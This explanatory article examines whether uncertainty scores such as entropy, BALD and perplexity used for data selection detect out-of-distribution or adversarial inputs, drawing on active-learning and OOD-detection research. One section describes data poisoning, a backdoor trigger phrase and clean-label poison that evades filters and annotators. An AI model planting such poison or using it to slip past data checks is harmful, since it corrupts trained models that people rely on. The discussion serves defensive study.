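# Does uncertainty-based data selection flag out-of-distribution or adversarial inputs?

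## How uncertainty scores choose training data

Uncertainty-based data selection uses a model's predictions to choose training data for a machine-learning model. The pool of candidates may contain photographs, sentences or whole web pages. A scorer, which is either the model in training or a separate model that usually takes less compute to run, makes a prediction for every candidate. A formula turns each prediction into a score, which determines whether the candidate enters the training set. Some formulas measure how widely the scorer spreads its probability over the possible answers. Others measure how little probability the scorer gave to the candidate's actual text.

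People use uncertainty scores to select data for two different purposes. Active learning researchers want to reduce human labelling, so they look for the examples a model would learn most from. Builders of text datasets mostly want to remove low-quality text. An input unlike anything in the scorer's training data, or one that somebody has tampered with, should be hard to predict, so the same scores might also flag such inputs. Whether they do is largely a question for experiment, but it also depends on what the formulas compute. Two small models with three classes are enough to construct an unfamiliar input on which all the common classification scores indicate confidence.

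### One round of active learning

Active learning exists because labelling data takes more time and money than collecting it. Settles (2009) notes in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that labelling speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and that annotating biomedical text often requires someone with a doctorate. In the usual, pool-based setup, a project starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. A rule called the acquisition function scores each example in the pool, and an annotator labels the highest-scoring ones.

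Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, ran this procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They first trained a small image network on 20 labelled digits, spread evenly over the ten classes. The network made predictions on the pool, which held nearly all the other training images, and the acquisition function used those predictions to rank the images. They added the ten top-ranked images and their labels to the training set, then trained again. MNIST already includes the labels; in a real project, an annotator would supply them. They ran this loop 100 times, each time using the latest network to score the remaining pool.

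Retraining matters because scores go out of date. Once a network has learned from a few sevens with a bar through the stem, it becomes less uncertain about other barred sevens, and they drop down the ranking. Ideally, one would retrain after selecting each example, but this takes too long with deep networks. As Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) point out in *BatchBALD*, it also means calling a medical specialist back to label each scan. Practitioners therefore select examples in batches and accept that the scores of later examples in each batch are slightly out of date.

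Selecting training data by uncertainty can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Gal and colleagues needed 835 images to reach 5% error on MNIST when they picked images at random, but only 295, 335 and 355 with three different uncertainty scores. A fourth score, an average of standard deviations, helped much less, requiring 695. Settles gives a smaller example in which a classifier had to tell newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 new labels, it reached 81% accuracy with uncertainty-based selection and 73% with random selection.

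These results assume that the labelled set and the pool come from the same distribution. Authors do not always state this assumption, but *A Unified Approach Towards Active Learning and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Schmidt, Schenk and colleagues, 2024) includes it in its definition of active learning. Everything in the MNIST pool is a digit, so a high score there can only mean a difficult digit, not an out-of-distribution input such as a photograph of a shoe. Difficult digits are usually worth labelling. The assumption is a strong one for a pool scraped from the internet.

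Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which the learning algorithm composed its own queries instead of drawing them from a pool of real data. The queries were images of handwritten characters for human annotators to label. Many contained no recognisable symbol, only hybrids of several characters, and the annotators could not label them sensibly. Drawing queries from a pool avoids this problem only to the extent that the pool itself is free of such images.

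### Scores from a single prediction

A classifier outputs one probability for each class, and the probabilities add up to 1. Write p(c) for the probability of class c, and p1 and p2 for the highest and second-highest probabilities. The three simplest scores are then:

- Least confidence: 1 − p1
- Margin: p1 − p2
- Predictive entropy: H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), with the sum running over all classes

High least confidence, high entropy and a small margin all indicate uncertainty, so margin-based selection selects the inputs with the smallest margins. Gal and colleagues call least confidence the "variation ratio", and it was the score that needed only 295 images. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With three classes and natural logarithms, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10.

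With two classes, least confidence, margin and entropy all produce the same ranking, with the inputs whose probabilities are closest to one half at the top. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. For example, margin selection ranks a prediction of (0.5, 0.5, 0) above one of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), because the gap between the top two probabilities is 0 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Least confidence (0.5 against 0.6) and entropy (0.69 against 1.09) both rank the second higher. Which ranking is better depends on the task, and these differences are small compared with what the scores have in common.

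These scores depend only on the output probabilities, so they don't directly measure how far an input lies from the training data. The probabilities must add up to 1 for any input. A classifier for cats, dogs and horses that receives a picture of a tractor therefore divides all its probability among those three classes, because it has no output for "none of these". The tractor gets a high uncertainty score if the probability is spread evenly, but a low one if most of it goes to a single class, as it would for an easily recognized horse.

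### Scores from several predictions

Even on ordinary data, entropy doesn't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. A digit written halfway between a 4 and a 9 will stay ambiguous however many digits the network has trained on, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. A clear digit in unusual handwriting may also get divided probabilities, but only because the network has trained on too few like it, which is called epistemic uncertainty. More labels reduce only the epistemic kind. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) noted in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that selection by entropy alone can go badly wrong because it keeps requesting labels near the boundary between classes, or in regions where the labels are mostly noise.

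Telling the two apart takes more than one prediction per input. The direct method is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same labelled data from different random starting points and collect a prediction from each. Settles reports that committees of two or three models have worked well in practice, but even three networks take three times as much compute to train as one. Gal and colleagues avoid the extra training by using dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at every step. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but Gal and colleagues leave it on and run each image through the network many times. Each pass uses a different part of the network and serves as one ensemble member. Passes through one network may be too similar to each other, though, so *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) combines dropout with an ensemble.

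For least confidence, margin and entropy the extra predictions change little: average the members' probabilities and apply the formula to the average. Houlsby and colleagues proposed a score that also uses the differences between members. They named it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD:

BALD = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

The first term is the predictive entropy, and the second is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. If every member makes the same uncertain prediction, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If the members are confident but favour different classes, the second term is close to zero, so the score is close to the full predictive entropy.

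Two ensemble members and three classes are enough to see how the scores behave. All values below use natural logarithms.

| Input | Member A | Member B | Least confidence | Margin | Predictive entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Disputed | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0 |

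On the ambiguous input, both members split their probability evenly between two classes. The average prediction is the same even split, so its entropy and each member's entropy are ln 2, or 0.69, and BALD is 0. On the disputed input, one member is certain of the first class and the other is certain of the second. The average is again an even split, so least confidence, margin and entropy have the same values as for the ambiguous input. But each member's entropy is now 0, so BALD is 0.69. BALD therefore separates the two inputs, as Houlsby and colleagues intended.

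The tractor is the unfamiliar input, and both members give 0.98 to the same wrong class. Entropy is 0.11 out of a possible 1.10, and BALD is 0 because the members agree. An active learning system would rank this picture below a slightly blurred cat with probabilities of (0.9, 0.1, 0), whose entropy is 0.33. None of the four scores helps here. The formulas allow such confident errors, but only measurement can show how often real networks make them on unfamiliar inputs.

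It might seem odd that a score designed to find informative examples gives zero to one whose true label would be such a correction. The derivation explains it. Houlsby and colleagues start from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and define the value of a label as the expected drop in uncertainty about them. Computed directly, this requires a fresh update of the model for every candidate and every label it might receive. They avoid the cost by observing that the quantity is a mutual information, which has the same value whether one computes it over parameters or over predictions, and computing it over predictions gives the BALD formula. The word to watch is "expected". *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) sets out the steps, and there the average runs over labels simulated from the model's own predictions. A label to which every member gives a probability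 of 0.01 therefore counts for almost nothing in the average. BALD measures how well a label would discriminate between the members at hand. It has no way of registering that all of them are wrong. (That paper's own alternative, expected predictive information gain or EPIG, and another score called reducible holdout loss also take account of whether an example is useful for the task.)

When inputs are selected in batches, adding up their individual BALD scores can count the same information more than once. Suppose the pool contains two copies of the disputed input, each with a score of 0.69. The scores add up to 1.39, but labelling one copy shows which member was right, so the other copy adds nothing and the pair is worth only 0.69. Kirsch and colleagues tested this on a version of MNIST in which every training image appeared three times with a little random noise. Selecting the ten inputs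 with the highest BALD scores in each round gave worse results than random selection. Their remedy, BatchBALD, scores the batch jointly, so it counts shared information once. With plain BALD, if an unwanted image in the pool gets a high score, its near-copies do too, and together they can fill the batch.

### Perplexity and training loss

A language model has no short list of classes to choose from. It predicts a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text of T tokens:

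Perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens) )

If the model gives each token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Common phrases in standard spelling have low perplexity, while garbled text, rare dialects and tables of numbers tend to have high perplexity.

Because perplexity is an average, a short strange passage in a long ordinary text has little effect on it. In a 200-token document with a perplexity of 20, replacing five tokens with ones to which the model gives a probability of one in ten thousand raises the perplexity to about 23.

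A perplexity filter for web text scores every document with a reference language model and discards those above a threshold. Nobody has to label the documents, because a language model trains on predicting the next token, which the text already contains. The filter therefore lacks an incidental safeguard of active learning, where a person looks at every example before it enters the training set and may notice that it doesn't belong. A web filter handles far more documents than anyone could read, and whatever passes goes straight into training.

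Data selection during fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a language model on a smaller set of chosen examples, works much more like active learning. *LEAD* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a selection loop for instruction tuning, where each example consists of an instruction and a response. The loop fine-tunes the model on the current selection, uses the updated model to estimate how useful every example in the dataset would be, and selects the next subset from those estimates. This loop has no annotator either, because the dataset already contains the responses.

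As their basic measure of uncertainty Lin and colleagues use the model's average loss per token on the recorded response, given the instruction. That is simply the logarithm of the perplexity of the response. They smooth it over successive rounds, because the raw loss fluctuates, and add an estimate of how much it will change at the next update. They also use an existing measure of difficulty, a ratio of two perplexities:

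Difficulty = perplexity of the response given the instruction ÷ perplexity of the response alone

A value well below 1 means that the instruction makes the response much easier to predict, while a value near 1 means that it hardly helps. LEAD groups the examples by difficulty, learns during training which groups are useful, and selects the examples with the highest smoothed loss within a group. Lin and colleagues report average gains of 6.1% to 10.8% over earlier methods while using 2.5% of the training data. These gains are in benchmark performance and don't show what kinds of examples were selected for their high loss.

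An example can have low entropy but high loss, because loss depends on the recorded answer and entropy does not. The unfamiliar input discussed earlier has probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and an entropy of 0.11. If the dataset records the first class as the answer, the loss is −ln 0.98, or 0.02. If it records the second class, the loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. A high loss therefore shows that the model's prediction conflicts with the recorded answer, but not which is wrong. A mislabelled example can look just like one that would correct a mistake by the model.

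### The same high score can admit an example or remove it

Active learning includes examples with high uncertainty scores on the assumption that difficult examples are instructive, while a perplexity filter discards high-scoring examples as noise. Each policy makes sense given its assumption, but the score alone is not enough to tell which assumption is right.

Schmidt and colleagues use the same quantity to choose training data and to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Their method, SISOM, takes an input's internal representation and divides its distance to the nearest labelled example of the predicted class by its distance to the nearest labelled example of any other class. For active learning, they request labels for the inputs with the highest ratios. For out-of-distribution detection, they put the ratio through a decreasing function, so that a high ratio is treated as evidence that the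 input is from another distribution. The full method also mixes in an uncertainty score when the classes are poorly separated. They find that methods made for one task do not transfer simply to the other. Still, if a pool contains both hard digits and shoes, choosing the inputs with the highest ratios will select some of the shoes for labelling.

Some pipelines apply both policies in succession. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (Azeemi, Qazi and Raza, 2026) presents one called ActivePrune. Running an acquisition function over a large pool is slow, so ActivePrune first reduces the pool. A very fast language model, which was trained on web text and predicts each token from the four before it, computes the perplexity of every candidate. The candidates with the lowest perplexity go into the reduced pool. A larger language model, with two billion parameters,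 then evaluates the high-perplexity candidates. The prompt requires a "yes" or "no" answer on whether the example is suitable for training, and the probability of "yes" serves as a quality score. The highest-scoring candidates join the reduced pool. An ordinary acquisition function, such as least confidence, then selects examples from this pool for the annotator to label.

Azeemi and colleagues pruned the pool to 25% of the data and labelled 1% of the full dataset in each round, simulating the annotator by revealing labels that the datasets already contained. For the IMDB collection of 25,000 film reviews, this meant 6,250 reviews after pruning and 250 labels per round. After five rounds of least-confidence selection from their pruned pool, a classifier of positive and negative reviews had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 93.11, compared with 92.98 without pruning and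 92.53 with random pruning. On a set of news articles, the unpruned pool did slightly better, at 94.40 against 94.30. The much larger gain was in speed. On a translation task, the whole procedure took 42,240 seconds, compared with 166,275 for the full pool.

ActivePrune discards text with high perplexity, then requests labels for text with high classification uncertainty. The two scores can disagree because they come from different models. Perplexity comes from a general model of web text, and least confidence comes from a classifier of film reviews. A lukewarm review in plain English has low perplexity and high classification uncertainty, so it survives pruning and goes to the annotator. An ecstatic review full of misspellings may have high perplexity and low classification uncertainty. Pruning removes it unless the larger model keeps it, but the acquisition function would not have chosen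 it anyway.

Examples pruned in one round can also return in a later one. After each round, ActivePrune lowers the perplexity of every remaining candidate by a tenth of its average distance from the perplexities of the newly labelled examples. This is meant to increase variety, and Azeemi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, neglected examples eventually get a chance to be selected. The most surprising texts benefit most. Suppose the labelled examples all have a perplexity of 100 and a strange document has 1,000. Its perplexity drops to 910 after one round and to about 690 after four. Five rounds would probably not be enough for the document to get through the first stage, but a long enough run would be, and a developer who relied on that stage to keep strange text out would have to account for this.

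Azeemi and colleagues measured how well the trained models performed their tasks, so their experiments provide limited evidence on whether such scores catch bad data. ActivePrune did better than the full pool in some settings, and they hypothesize that this was because it removed noisy examples. They also warn that pruning may remove more of some subpopulations than of others, as one would expect if unusual but good writing has high perplexity.

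### The inputs that such a score might catch

"Bad data" covers several largely unrelated things. Most of the examples will use a film review classifier.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the scorer's training data. It may belong to a new class, like a cake recipe in a pool of film reviews, which is neither a positive review nor a negative one. Or it may belong to a familiar class but look different, like a film review that speech-recognition software has transcribed without punctuation. Researchers also separate near from far OOD inputs. In the pool of film reviews, a book review would be near and the recipe far. Schmidt and colleagues give examples from standard image collections. For a model of handwritten digits, small colour photographs of objects are far OOD. For a model trained on one collection of such photographs, a similar collection with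 other kinds of object is near OOD. The benchmark they use ranks near cases as harder to detect.

An outlier is a rare example that comes from the right distribution, such as a genuine film review written as a sonnet. Settles explains that uncertainty-based selection is prone to choosing outliers because an isolated point can lie exactly on the boundary between two classes and so have the highest score in the pool, even though its label would reveal little about the other examples. One correction he discusses multiplies the uncertainty score by the example's average similarity to the rest of the pool, which lowers the sonnet's score. It would also lower the score of a single recipe, but if a third of the pool were recipes, they would resemble each other and their scores would stay fairly high.

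An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered or written to make a model err or learn something unwanted. For example, a person might swap words in a hostile review for synonyms until the classifier calls it positive. An adversarial input that goes into the training data is a poisoned example. Somebody might plant reviews that contain an odd phrase, such as "a proper Tuesday film", and label them all positive regardless of content, so that the trained classifier calls any review with that phrase positive. Hidden behaviour like this, which appears only when a chosen trigger is present, is a backdoor. In a variant called clean-label poison, the planted reviews really are favourable, so their labels are correct and an annotator who checks them will find nothing wrong.

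Misaligned data would teach a model behaviour that its developer does not want, even if the text is fluent and accurate. For example, an assistant's training data might include a courteous, well-organised answer that correctly explains how to get into a neighbour's wireless network.

Every poisoned example is adversarial by definition, but otherwise an input can belong to one of these categories without belonging to the others. Whether an input is OOD depends on the scorer's training data, so the same text can be OOD for one scorer and not for another. The cake recipe is OOD for the review classifier, but a language model trained on web text, which includes thousands of recipes, gives it a low perplexity. In a pipeline like ActivePrune, the recipe could easily pass the first stage and reach a classifier that was trained on nothing like it. The recipe is not adversarial, because nobody meant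 it to cause harm. Whether an input is adversarial depends on someone's intent, which may not show in the statistics of the text. For example, a clean-label review with the Tuesday phrase can be statistically as ordinary as the examples around it in the pool.

Whether data is misaligned depends on the developer's wishes, which do not appear in any of the formulas. The person who wrote the answer about the wireless network may have thought it helpful, and the answer need not be an outlier or OOD. The more answers of this kind the scoring model was trained on, the lower this one's perplexity is likely to be, and a filter that keeps low-perplexity text will keep it.

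## What theory predicts about uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

A model can be wrong and still score as certain under the common uncertainty formulas, as with the tractor that both ensemble members assigned to the same wrong class. How prone a trained model is to such errors depends on the functions it can represent and the assumptions it starts from. Some models become certain as inputs move away from the training data, while others become less certain. A few learning algorithms have mathematical guarantees that hold even when an adversary chooses the inputs, but these guarantees require assumptions that a pool of web pages only partly satisfies.

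### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the whole practice of detecting OOD inputs with a model that has only learned to classify familiar ones. For uncertainty scores, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a classifier for telling its own classes apart and for nothing else.
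2. Its uncertainty therefore expresses doubt about which of those classes is the right label.
3. Whether an input is OOD depends on the distribution it came from, not on which label fits it best.
4. A familiar input can leave the label in doubt, and an OOD input can leave it in no doubt at all.
5. Some detection errors will therefore remain wherever one sets the threshold.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which requires both that a classifier can be confidently wrong on OOD inputs and that it can be unsure about familiar ones. Li and colleagues illustrate the first case with a classifier of cars and trucks that receives a picture of a dog. If the dog happens to have the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier will confidently call it a truck. A small network that they trained on cars and trucks did this. They illustrate the second case with ImageNet, a large collection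 of labelled photographs, many of which contain objects from several classes. A classifier should be unsure how to label such a photograph, even though it comes from the training distribution. Similarly, in the pool of film reviews, a lukewarm review can get the same uncertainty score as a cake recipe.

The premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Although doubt about the label is different from being OOD, the two could occur together often enough for doubt to be a useful signal. The five steps don't establish how often they do, so this has to be measured, and in Li and colleagues' tests the connection was often poor.

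Distance-based scores face a similar problem. The SISOM ratio of Schmidt and colleagues compares internal representations, which helps only if those representations contain the relevant difference. A network can learn to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks without any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, and Li and colleagues found that such a network represented cats and dogs almost identically.

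Li and colleagues argue that adding a class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the OOD inputs that turn up later, which a developer often can't predict. They view training on larger and more varied data more favorably because it gives a model more features to use, but they found that errors remained even in very large models.

### Rare inputs and foreign inputs

Part of this argument doesn't apply to perplexity, because a language model doesn't choose from a short list of classes. Perplexity in effect estimates the density p(x), which is how likely the familiar distribution is to produce the input x. Low density might seem to be what "out-of-distribution" means.

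Li and colleagues reply that density is a different quantity from p(OOD | x), the probability that an input is OOD given what it looks like. Bayes' rule shows what is missing. With ID for "in-distribution":

p(OOD | x) / p(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [p(OOD) / p(ID)]

A model of familiar data supplies only p(x | ID), the likelihood of an input x under the in-distribution source. It contains no information about p(x | OOD), the likelihood of x under the out-of-distribution source, or how common OOD inputs are.

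Li and colleagues illustrate the gap with two normal distributions. Familiar inputs are numbers drawn from one with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs are drawn from one with mean 2 and variance 1. The points x = −1 and x = 1 have the same familiar density, 0.24, but the OOD density is 0.24 at x = 1 and 0.004 at x = −1. If familiar and OOD inputs are equally common, an input at 1 has a 50% chance of being OOD and an input at −1 has a 2% chance, yet any score based only on familiar density is the same for both.

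In this example, density is not the best score for detecting OOD inputs. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that they score a random OOD input above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing. Using the exact density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.86, while scoring each input by its value x, so that larger numbers look more suspicious, gives 0.92. Li and colleagues observe that modelling the familiar data with a bell curve whose mean is infinitely far to the left produces this better detector, even though such a curve describes the data about as badly as possible.

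Scoring by x is the better detector here, but choosing it requires knowing that the OOD inputs lie to the right. If their mean were −2 instead, scoring by x would give an AUROC of 0.08, while density would still give 0.86. Low density is a sensible choice for someone who knows nothing about the OOD source.

The example also shows limits on learning OOD detection. A detector chosen before any OOD inputs are seen can't be the best one for both an OOD mean of 2 and an OOD mean of −2. More familiar data won't help, since the example already assumes perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution. Even with complete knowledge of both distributions, no score can do better than 0.92, because the distributions overlap.

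Text is difficult in practice because many texts are rare but still in-distribution. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that learns how common each breed is may give any particular dog a hundredth of the probability of any particular cat, so every dog looks out-of-distribution. Similarly, there are far more ways to write an original paragraph than a standard copyright notice, so the paragraph will have higher perplexity even if both are typical of the training data.

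### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

Density estimates tend to fall when inputs are far enough from the training data, but a classifier's uncertainty may not rise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for ReLU networks, a very common type, uncertainty eventually falls as inputs move farther away.

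Each layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces the negative results with zero. Because that replacement is linear on either side of zero, the network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input plus constants. These outputs, one per class, are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

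Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it later. As there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of each class k has the form

f(k) = α·s(k) + a(k)

where the slope s(k) and the constant a(k) no longer change. If class m has the largest slope, the softmax gives it the probability

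p(m) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α·[s(k) − s(m)] + a(k) − a(m)))

with the sum running over all the other classes. Every difference s(k) − s(m) is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and p(m) tends to 1. With three classes, slopes of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and constants of zero, the highest probability is 0.47 at α = 1, 0.87 at α = 5 and 0.9997 at α = 20. Predictive entropy falls from 1.05 to 0.003 along the way. By then x may look like nothing in the training data.

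The proof requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in the last region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a standard way to make a network less confident, only raises the α needed to reach a given confidence.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem needs α to be free to grow. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so an image scaled up by 20 is usually no longer a valid image. To see what happens in practice, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They then forced the scaled noise back into the permitted pixel range, where the theorem no longer applies. Four normally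 trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be unsure about noise. This raised the median factor from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST, but the factor stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a version of the photographs with a hundred classes.

Radial basis function (RBF) networks with a softmax output become uncertain far from the training data, so the softmax alone does not cause overconfidence there. These networks build each logit from bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this and gave an explicit distance at which it happens.

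The theorem also applies to only one network at a time. Far enough from the training data, every member of an ensemble will be almost certain of some class, but the theorem doesn't imply that they will all choose the same one. If they disagree, BALD can flag the input even though every member is overconfident.

### A regression in which uncertainty grows with distance

Some models err in the opposite direction. The simplest example predicts a number y from a number x by the rule y = wx + noise, with a single weight w to learn. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and that before seeing any data the model treats w as normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. This starting assumption is called the prior. The prediction wx then has variance x², and BALD, the information that a label would give about w, is

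BALD(x) = ½ ln(1 + x²)

The score is 0.35 at x = 1 and 2.31 at x = 10, and it has no upper limit. Here a high score indicates an input far from the training data, provided that such inputs are large. At x = 0 the score would be zero even if no training input had been near 0, because every value of w gives the same prediction there.

An active learner would select the most remote input in the pool. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, describe this as a general weakness of BALD, which ignores what inputs the trained model will have to handle. In their one-dimensional example, the score is highest at plus or minus infinity. They conclude that a larger pool can make the trained model worse. Adding candidates usually introduces some that are more extreme than any already in the pool.

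The one-weight model shows how this works. If the pool is a sample from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the most extreme of 100 candidates typically lies about 2.7 from zero and has a score of 1.06. Among a million candidates, the most extreme typically lies about 5 from zero and has a score of 1.62. With a pool scraped from the internet, where the extremes may be corrupted files or pages in an unknown format, one would expect much stranger selections. (Kirsch and colleagues propose to score candidates with EPIG instead, by what their labels would reveal about predictions on the inputs that matter.)

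Selecting x = 10 can still be useful. If y really is linear in x, one label at x = 10 gives as much information about w as a hundred labels at x = 1. The selection does harm when the linear relation no longer holds at that distance, or when the label is meaningless. BALD can't account for either case, because it is computed as if the model's form were correct everywhere.

### Epistemic uncertainty can fade as familiar data accumulate

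One reply to Li and colleagues is that BALD has a clear advantage over entropy because it discounts inputs that are merely ambiguous. They answer that epistemic uncertainty, which BALD estimates, concerns the model's parameters and disappears as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited familiar data, the parameters would be known exactly and epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input. If epistemic uncertainty measured whether inputs were OOD, no input would then be OOD, which is absurd.

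The one-weight model behaves as they describe. After n observations at x = 1, the variance of w falls to 1/(n + 1), and the score becomes ½ ln(1 + x²/(n + 1)). The score at x = 10 drops from 2.31 with no observations to about 0.005 after 10,000, even though all of those observations were at x = 1.

A fixed threshold therefore fails, because a cut-off of 0.1 would flag x = 10 at the start but not after the 10,000 observations. A ranking is less affected. The score at x = 1 is by then only 0.00005, so x = 10 still scores about a hundred times higher, and an active learner would still choose it first.

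A score that also includes ordinary noise loses most of that contrast. The total variance, which counts both the doubt about w and the noise, is 1.0001 at x = 1 and 1.01 at x = 10. Familiar inputs with slightly more noise would outrank the remote one. Li and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a small image classifier. Their score, the highest class probability after averaging over plausible parameters, also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Detection got worse as the training set grew, approaching the performance of a model with no epistemic uncertainty.

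### Priors that keep uncertainty high away from the data

A Bayesian model keeps track of all the parameter values or functions that remain plausible. Whether its uncertainty fades on unfamiliar inputs depends on the prior. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) illustrates this with a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data have shown that g is correct, no uncertainty remains anywhere, even where there were no data. For a Bayesian model to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, its prior has to allow many functions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

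Gaussian processes make it possible to specify such a prior directly. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, and its kernel k(x, x′) determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. D'Angelo and Henning write the remaining variance at a new input x* as

variance(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ β(i)·k(x*, x(i))

where the sum runs over the training inputs x(i) and the weights β(i) depend on the data and on x*. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the sum is what the training data remove. With the RBF kernel, k falls off smoothly with the distance between two inputs, and k(x*, x*) is the same everywhere. Uncertainty therefore starts at a constant level and drops only near training data. D'Angelo and Henning describe it, loosely, as a constant minus p(x).

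One-weight regression is also a Gaussian process, with the kernel k(x, x′) = xx′. Its initial uncertainty is x² rather than a constant. The values at any two non-zero inputs are perfectly correlated, so observations at x = 1 also reduce the uncertainty at x = 10. The table compares it with an RBF kernel whose variance and length scale are both 1, again with a noise variance of 1.

| Model | Observations at x = 1 | BALD at x = 0 | BALD at x = 1 | BALD at x = 10 |
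|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | none | 0 | 0.35 | 2.31 |
| One weight | 10,000 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| RBF kernel | none | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| RBF kernel | 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.00005 | 0.35 |

With the RBF kernel, ten thousand observations at x = 1 do not change the uncertainty score at x = 10. The argument that uncertainty fades therefore depends on a model in which familiar data also determine predictions for distant inputs.

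Neural networks can come close to either kind of behaviour. Infinitely wide networks correspond to Gaussian processes whose kernel depends on the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel of common ReLU networks lacks both useful properties. Its uncertainty before training varies from input to input, and they could not relate the kernel to any measure of distance. Networks that use a cosine instead of the ReLU, or that use RBF units, have kernels much closer to the RBF kernel. On simple problems, finite-width networks of each type behaved like their infinite counterparts.

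D'Angelo and Henning are nevertheless sceptical about using this in practice. The link between uncertainty and p(x) is likely to deteriorate badly as the number of dimensions grows. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If two images of a seven differ by 0.1 in each pixel, the RBF kernel in the table gives them a value of 0.02, so training on one would leave the model almost completely uncertain about the other. A longer length scale would raise the kernel value for the two sevens, but it would also raise it for other pairs of images. Even if the link held perfectly, a score that tracks p(x) would still have the problem shown by the two bell curves.

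They also describe a conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting well. They compared the RBF kernel with a periodic kernel on data with a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel roughly halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty no longer showed where the training data had been. If the pattern continues, confidence far from the training data is justified. A model that generalises well should therefore be confident about some unfamiliar inputs, but that confidence counts as a failure in OOD detection.

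### Learners that may decline to answer

The two-function model also suggests a more careful learner that answers only when all the remaining possibilities agree. Suppose that one of ten rules correctly labels every input. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and abstains whenever those rules disagree. It never gives a wrong answer. Each time it abstains, it receives the true label, which eliminates at least one rule, so it can abstain at most nine times. This holds even if an adversary picks the inputs.

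Theorists study this kind of guarantee as "knows what it knows" learning. It requires a correct rule to be among the candidates, and the number of candidates also matters. If the rule is an unknown cut-off on a line, there are infinitely many candidates, and an adversary can always present an input between the highest known negative and the lowest known positive. The learner then has to abstain forever or risk an error. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn when arbitrary inputs arrive one at a time.

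Goldwasser and colleagues get around this by giving the learner all the test inputs at once, without labels. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on labelled examples from the familiar distribution.
2. Search for another classifier that gives the same answers as h on all the training examples but different answers on many of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
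4. Repeat until no alternative disagrees with h on more than a small share of the test inputs that remain.

The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is one of the available classifiers. This rule agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on many of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would be an alternative that disagrees with h on many of them, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

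Like BALD, Rejectron uses disagreement, but it searches every classifier of the permitted type for one that fits the training data and contradicts h. This wider search helps because the few networks in an ensemble may all make the same mistake about the tractor. An adversary who finds one input that h misclassifies can submit it a thousand times. Each copy may look normal on its own, so Rejectron needs the whole batch to detect the suspicious cluster.

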